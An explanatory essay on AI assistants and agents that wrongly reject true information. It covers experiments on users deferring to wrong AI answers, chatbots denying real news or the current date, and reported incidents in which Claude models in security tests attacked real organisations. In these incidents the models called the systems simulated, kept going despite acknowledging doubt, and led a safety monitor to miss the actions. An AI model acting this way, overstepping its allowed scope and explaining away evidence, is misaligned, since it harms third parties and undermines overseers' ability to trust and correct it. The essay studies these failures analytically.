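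### Following an assistant that nobody told to persuade

Shaw and Nave (2026) put less pressure on participants in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They set seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

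In the first study, which had 359 participants, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it. Wrong answers therefore reduced the number of problems people solved by about three in ten. Right answers had a larger effect, reducing the number they got wrong by almost half.

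When participants consulted the assistant, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting the assistant, so the 79.8% doesn't show how many gave up a correct one. The wrong answer was also the tempting one, so many of them would have chosen it anyway.

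Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, though about half of its answers were wrong. In a later study that measured confidence after each problem, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. That study also paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. Because the study combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them helped.

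### Professionals

Expertise gives people more grounds for rejecting a false correction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

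*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) offers a better comparison for measuring harm, because nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The table counts any suspicion of an aneurysm on those scans as an error.

| | Compared with | Errors in the comparison | Errors with wrong advice |
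|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Right advice | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | Right advice | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | Right advice | 17.7% | 54.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | No advice | 36.7% | 76.7% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | No advice | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | No advice | 36.7% | 36.7% |

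Experience helped in both studies. The false markings had no visible effect on the very experienced readers of brain scans, but there were so few of these readers that the result could easily be luck. The mammogram figures overstate the harm of wrong advice because the comparison is with correct advice, which probably prevented some errors.

Neither of the studies above used a language model that could explain its diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors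 consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors with error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those with the flawed set in 76.1%. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group was right in only about 62% of the altered ones, despite the doctors' training. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the missed diagnoses the doctors would have reached on their own.

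### Length, confidence and doubt

Users can't see a model's internal confidence, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well they do this. In their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right.

Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' own word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models but about 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the standard explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

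Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.57 when the answer was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and 0.54 when it came with a long explanation. A false correction with a paragraph about Silva's years in Manchester may therefore be more convincing than a short one, even though the paragraph doesn't show whether he has left.

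Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses to explanations where the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer than the model's. A user who was right to begin with already has a better answer, so an honest "I am not sure" could help her more.

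An assistant can also mislead people by expressing doubt. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Its unsure replies often began by saying that the event was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support. Belief in the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about did not change significantly, but belief in the four that it called false did. An assistant that admits it has no information therefore appears to do much less damage to a user who is right than one that denies the claim. An assistant could reduce the risk to users who are wrong by giving the date of its information instead of calling the event possible.

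### After the false correction

A user who doubts a correction can look it up, but this doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research a model's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when these were wrong. In a separate study, participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Similarly, in Si and colleagues' table, two-sided arguments raised accuracy where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it where it was right.

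A later correction can reverse false persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief, and later corrections reversed the increase. But participants whose model had argued for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those whose model had argued against it. People who have been misled may therefore feel no need to look for a correction, and in everyday use no one is there to provide one.

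How long the effect of a false correction lasts in ordinary life is still unclear. Jones and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave, measured answers within a single session and then told participants about the deception. A real user might repeat the false claim to others, or come across the truth the next day.

The experiments also provide little evidence about users with strong first-hand knowledge. A student who is 95% sure of a physics answer can be argued out of it because she reached it by reasoning. It is harder to argue someone out of believing that Silva plays for Real Madrid if she watched him play for them last night. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had done better than people or the model alone, and concluded that participants' knowledge of things the model didn't know had probably contributed. A person who answers from her own knowledge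 where she has it, and defers to the model elsewhere, can do well without being able to spot the model's mistakes.

Memory can also mislead people. One worker in Si and colleagues' study accepted a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because they had once toured the prison and seemed to remember the room. A better test would be to recruit people with recent, verifiable experience of a fact, have an assistant with outdated information contradict them during an ordinary task, and ask them again a week later what they believe.

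## Reports from deployed assistants and agents

On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. Claude and Gemini searched the web and answered correctly. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises content drawn from the web in real time, also denied the capture. Either of these two assistants could have wrongly corrected a user who mentioned the capture that day.

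### Denying the news

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the earlier error on ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. One question on each date is weak evidence, and there was far more news to find by the 5th. But Claude and Gemini, which also have training cutoffs, had found enough two days earlier.

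Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots rely on an automated routing system to decide when to search. The companies don't disclose how it decides. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on the answer. When a user takes a startling event for granted, either she is badly misinformed or the assistant's information is badly out of date, and a search would often settle which. A router that uses less computing power on startling questions will therefore skip searches where they are most useful.

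The wording of the denials did further harm. Perplexity correctly wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which would have been a decent answer with an offer to check for later news. But it told the user that any sensational claims she was seeing probably came from misinformation. CJR worries that replies like this persuade people that someone has manipulated them. Such replies also discredit in advance the news reports that could show users the chatbot is wrong.

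Wired advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objects that users can't see whether the router has sent their question to a search, and it calls the failure a product defect. That seems right for a product sold as current. A warning would also do little to help someone who half remembers a headline and has no strong reason to doubt the chatbot's flat denial.

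Assistants have argued with users about the date. In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which was already in cinemas. Bing insisted that the film wasn't out yet because the year was still 2022, and when the user said that a phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described on X how Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it called them fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini found the date and apologised.

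Bing dismissed evidence against its belief by blaming the phone, and Gemini did so by blaming the user. An assistant that responds this way is very hard to correct from inside the conversation, because any evidence the user offers comes from a source it already treats as unreliable. Karpathy gave Gemini good evidence, but it explained all of it away. Search results did correct Gemini, possibly because they did not come from him.

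### The same scepticism, aimed at propaganda

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done the damage. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six pointed out that Ukraine hadn't.

A question about why the United States captured Maduro also presupposes a surprising recent event that is missing from a model's training data. A chatbot that rejects such premises without checking will correctly reject the one about the monastery, but it will also reject the one about Maduro, which is true.

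NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested chatbots on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. All the chatbots could search the web. On average they debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, under a fairly strict standard that required an answer to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately in the body and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one story because its warning that it couldn't find official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph. The summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than the chatbots, though Google's summaries got most of the stories right. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

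This result shows that chatbots with search often resist falsehoods from their users. But every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often chatbots wrongly correct true claims, and small differences in that rate would matter a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 users each ask about a surprising recent event, and 900 of the events happened. A chatbot rejects 75 of the 100 false stories, as in NPR's test. Suppose also, as in the earlier chat example, that wrongly correcting a user does four times as much harm as rightly correcting one does good.

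| Share of true stories it rejects | True corrections | False corrections | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 9 | +39 |
| 2% | 75 | 18 | +3 |
| 5% | 75 | 45 | −105 |

All three versions would get the same NPR score. With these invented figures, a chatbot that wrongly rejects just over one in fifty true stories does more harm than good.

The monastery answers were good because some chatbots had evidence against the story. Gemini traced it to a Russian campaign to deflect blame for the strike. Perplexity offered a similar explanation for the news about Maduro, but the raid was real, so Perplexity can't have had reports that something else had happened. An assistant that calls a story misinformation should be able to cite a source for that claim.

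Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propagandists create that situation on purpose, but it also arises in the first hours after an event, before reliable reporting is available. Even an assistant that always searches would therefore sometimes find little besides rumours.

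NPR also quotes Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell. He advises users to ask the chatbot to try again and look at the evidence and sources, which he says usually improves the answer. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it fits what Lee found about letting models reconsider.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots over five months. In most of them, the chatbot accepted a fake. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini all said that an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission was real. In some cases, the chatbot rejected something true. Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, when he was. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, but it showed a real fire in 2020.

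The fire footage had been circulating with a false caption, so there was reason to be suspicious of it, but Gemini rejected the wrong thing. A user who doubted the caption would have replaced one false belief with another, and a user who recognised the market would have received a false correction. Having the right answer online did not prevent the mistake, which Gemini repeated after Full Fact had written about it.

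Grok accepted many of the fakes and also denied that Mamdani was mayor, so making it more sceptical of every claim would not have fixed both problems.

### How often it happens

These reports show that deployed assistants sometimes deny true things, but not how often. The Maduro case shows one way this happens. The assistant skips the search, treats its old information as current, and then concludes that the user is repeating someone else's lie. The way cases come to light biases any estimate of frequency both upward and downward.

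False corrections look more common than they are because people share screenshots of spectacular failures, not of a chatbot giving the right date. But users who believe a false correction don't know there is anything to report. If an assistant told the woman from the railway example that her grandfather's village did have a station, no journalist would hear of it. The cases that reach the press are probably the least harmful kind, because the user was certain and the truth was easy to check. Bing's user could see the date on a phone, and Wired knew about the raid.

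The companies could measure how often the user was right when the assistant told her she was wrong about something recent, by sampling such conversations and checking each one against what is now known. They would also need to count how often the assistant let a user's false claim pass, because the first measure alone would only teach them how to make the assistant correct users less often.

### Agents that took real systems for part of an exercise

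An agent that holds a false belief may act on it before anyone can check it, as several companies found during security tests in 2026. The risk is lower with a chatbot that wrongly denies a news event, because the user can still check a newspaper.

In these tests, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", by breaking into a simulated target. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and in four incidents Claude models got into the systems of real, unrelated organisations. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In September 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of how the models had reasoned.

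Everyone involved was mistaken at the start. The people who wrote the instructions believed what they told the model, and the model wasn't ignoring a user who told it the truth. The incidents therefore test whether a model revises a false belief when the evidence goes against it, rather than whether it defers to a person who is right. If anything, the models gave the instructions too much weight, and a general rule to trust the user more would not have helped.

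The four models did not share one false belief, and only two of them claimed to be in a simulation.

| Model | What it wrongly took to be true | What it did with signs to the contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Explained them away, or set the question aside |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and the machines it found belonged to other contestants | Tested whether the internet was real, misread the results, and later stopped |
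| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | Recognised that the company was real, but didn't check that it had permission |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The outside machines were part of the exercise | Briefly wondered whether they were unrelated, and carried on |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name, and acted on its conclusion that the organisers must have meant it to go there. OpenAI's models made the same mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as a test's fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

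Anthropic was assessing its own models here. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings.

### The same evidence, in isolation and during the run

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published malicious software where anyone could download it and later got into a real security company's database. The model had plenty of signs that it was on the real internet. To test whether it could recognise them, Anthropic showed each piece of output it had received during the incident, alone, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, about 1%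 of its actions. It described the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether it was real the other 27%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because researchers asked the copies a direct question and nobody asked the model anything during its run. But among the cases where the model didn't ignore the question, it still read only about 1.5% as real.

The original model's instructions also said it had no internet access, information the copies didn't have. This was a reason to lean towards "simulated", but repeated signs of reality should have outweighed it over the almost 1,900 actions Mythos 5 took. Suppose the instructions made the model 99.9% sure of the simulation, odds of 999 to 1, and each independent sign of reality was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten signs the odds would be about even, and after twenty they would be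 about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet.

That calculation is weakest in assuming that the signs are independent. A good enough simulation would produce them all together, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that builders of such tests often include realistic details. In the most extreme case, the internal research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Every sign of reality is as likely in a perfect replica as on the real internet, so no sign can count against that explanation. In the train example, "the user is misinformed" could likewise explain whatever happened next. Such an explanation can still be judged by how likely it was to begin with. Hardly anyone would copy the whole internet for one exercise, while misconfigured networks are common.

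Mythos 5 was also wrong about the date. When the systems' clocks showed 2026, it took this as proof that someone had staged the environment. Bing and Gemini made the same error about the date, and here it supported the belief that made everything else look fake.

The internal research model did run experiments to find out whether the internet was real. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to the real internet. The model itself read only 31% that way, and it called 38% a sign of simulation and 24% ambiguous. When researchers replayed this stage, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. So making an assistant check before it acts isn't sufficient if it then interprets the results in favor of what it already believes.

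### A belief that hardened as the plan went on

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the software. Over that time, the model had invested more in its plan, but the evidence had not shifted in favour of a simulation.

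When a run grows too long for a model to hold in full, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. After the second such summary, the share of answers acknowledging a possible effect on real systems rose again, to about 40%. Anthropic notes the increase without explaining it. Losing the details of its earlier arguments may have helped the model reconsider the situation, much as Gemma 3 changed its answers more readily when researchers hid its first choice.

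One of Anthropic's monitors, built on a language model and meant to catch bad behaviour, made a similar mistake when Anthropic ran it over the incident. When the monitor was given Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

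This is a practical case for Christensen's principle of Independence. A second opinion is useful if it comes from the evidence, but a model that first reads another model's argument may repeat its mistake. To check an agent's overrides, a developer could show a fresh copy of the model the raw results and ask what they indicate, without saying what the agent concluded. This would expose errors that come from being committed to a plan, but not errors that come from training, such as an outdated fact, because the copy, like those in Anthropic's experiment, is the same model.

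### Whether the model believed what it wrote

In its July report, Anthropic said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Anthropic withdrew this account in September. It now says that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

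Several experiments led to the change of mind. In one, researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed the network was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. Kanaan and colleagues found the same gap between stated belief and action in models that acted on notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

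In one exchange from another experiment, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and put the true figure at 1 to 2% or less. In 56% of such exchanges, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Under the cost rule, with the invented figures for the mass email, 95% confidence is not enough to act. The model could have concluded from its first estimate that it shouldn't proceed, but it lowered the estimate instead.

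The model also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%). Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak hints of unexpressed doubt, though Anthropic warns that these tools can produce false results. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

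When Mythos 5 was told plainly, in one added line, that a machine was live on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model acted more as if it was defending a conclusion for as long as it could than making an honest estimate, though its stated belief wasn't a pure pretence.

That makes these cases harder to fix than Silva's transfer. The quiz writer's assistant holds its false belief only because it lacks current information, so supplying that information would correct it. Mythos 5 had current information but also had a reason not to use it. A confidence threshold would not help, since an agent biased toward proceeding can always report a higher number.

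### The right question for the wrong belief

Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, because the model had already identified it as real. In replays, it engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time, and about 67% of the time after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced engagement to about 23%, nearly all of which was only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

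Its mistake was about permission, and Anthropic found that its answer depended on how people asked. When asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The follow-up is better for the same reason that "When did he move?" is better than "Are you sure?". An assistant could ask itself a question like this before an override, but the question would need to be about the belief that the action depends on. For the quiz email, it would ask what date its information about Silva is from, and for the programmer's function, whether anyone has said that the zero is a bug.

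Reminders also work better when they are recent. When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a reminder from researchers that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. After one turn of its own activity, the rate fell to 55%, and after three, to 40%. A line about humility at the top of a long task may have little effect by the time the agent needs it.

### The model that stopped

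Late in its run, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack without being told to. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism because the model was its most recent.

The September replays suggest that whether the model stops is more a matter of luck. Replayed from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If it kept going for the same settled reason in all the other replays, it might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

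The model's beliefs still affected its behavior. It backed off every time researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated.

Making it easier for the model to quit its task also helped a great deal. Its original target had shut down partway through, so it could no longer complete the task as intended. When researchers rewrote the instructions to say that it could end a task that had become impossible, with a justification and without penalty, it did so within four turns of losing its target in every replay. When they offered the same exit later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work, and it went on to attack outsiders.

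The equivalent for an everyday assistant is being able to say, "I can't book this train because the line is closed, according to my information from [date]." An assistant that must make a booking has a reason to find an interpretation that justifies one.

### Beyond one misconfigured test

The false instruction about internet access doesn't explain everything. In a separate incident with Mythos 5, British government testers had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model took actions outside the test's scope, affecting real people, in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was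 targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

These conditions were unusual, though. The models were told to attack something and lacked the safeguards that come with the released versions, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its own follow-up tests weaken that conclusion slightly. In simulated programming tasks that were unrelated to security and impossible to complete within the set limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 15% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 never did.

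Four incidents don't establish how often this happens. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as severe, but most of those runs didn't combine real internet access with an impossible task, and nobody knows how many did.

Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the security test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was fake. The environment was fake in these runs, so the test can't show whether they would wrongly label a real network as fake.

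Anthropic didn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified a plausible contributor. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may learn to assume it is in one. That assumption is usually correct during training, so the model has no reason to drop it. An assistant trained only on cases where the user's information is outdated and its own is current would learn to trust its own facts in much the same way.

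Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic released it, but now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the impossible tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.
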